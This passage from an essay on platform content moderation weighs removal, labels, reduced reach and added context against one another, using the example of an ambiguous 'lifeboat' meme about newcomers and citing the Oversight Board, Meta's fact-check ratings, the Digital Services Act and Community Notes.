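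When a platform misjudges a post, removing it does more damage than any other action the platform could take. The Oversight Board applies a test from human rights law, under which a restriction on speech is necessary only if nothing less restrictive would provide the same protection. A majority of the board thought Meta's ban on Holocaust denial passed this test. The case for removing the lifeboat drawing is much weaker, because the drawing makes no false claim about a known atrocity and other people can easily reply to it.

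Labels are milder, but they can require the same judgement about intent. The ratings that fact-checkers give posts on Meta's platforms include "Missing context" and "Satire", as Meta notes in a report under the EU's code on disinformation. "Satire" is the right label for only some of the lifeboat posts, and a moderator who sees only the file can't tell which. "Missing context" is safer but leaves readers without that context. The notice that worked in Garrett and Poulsen's experiments relied on the publisher describing itself as humorous, which someone who posts a meme may not do.

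Reducing the reach of posts instead of deleting them spreads the harm to mocking posters more widely but doesn't remove it. If all 1,000 posts would have reached equally large audiences, halving their reach takes as many views in total from the 400 mocking posters as deleting 200 of their posts. Reduced reach is also harder to challenge than deletion, because a poster may think that nobody liked his joke. The Digital Services Act addresses this by requiring platforms to give users reasons when they demote a post for breaking the rules.

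Adding context depends less on what the poster meant than other moderation responses do. The figures about empty homes are true and relevant under both posts, so the platform can add them without accusing anybody. They also address the drawing's implied claim that the town is full, which a verdict of "false" could not do. EFF likewise favours responses to misinformation other than censorship, including fact-checking.

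But someone who knows the figures has to write the note before most people have seen the post. On X, a Community Note appears only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. A note about empty homes might pass, but one that calls the drawing xenophobic probably wouldn't. Even a good note addresses only the factual part of the message, not the contempt for the newcomers.

A note isn't enough for some posts. A voter who believes a false polling date may miss the election before reading the correction. If someone posts the lifeboat drawing under a refugee family's address with a date and time, the context makes it a threat even if the poster calls it a joke, and the platform should remove it at once.
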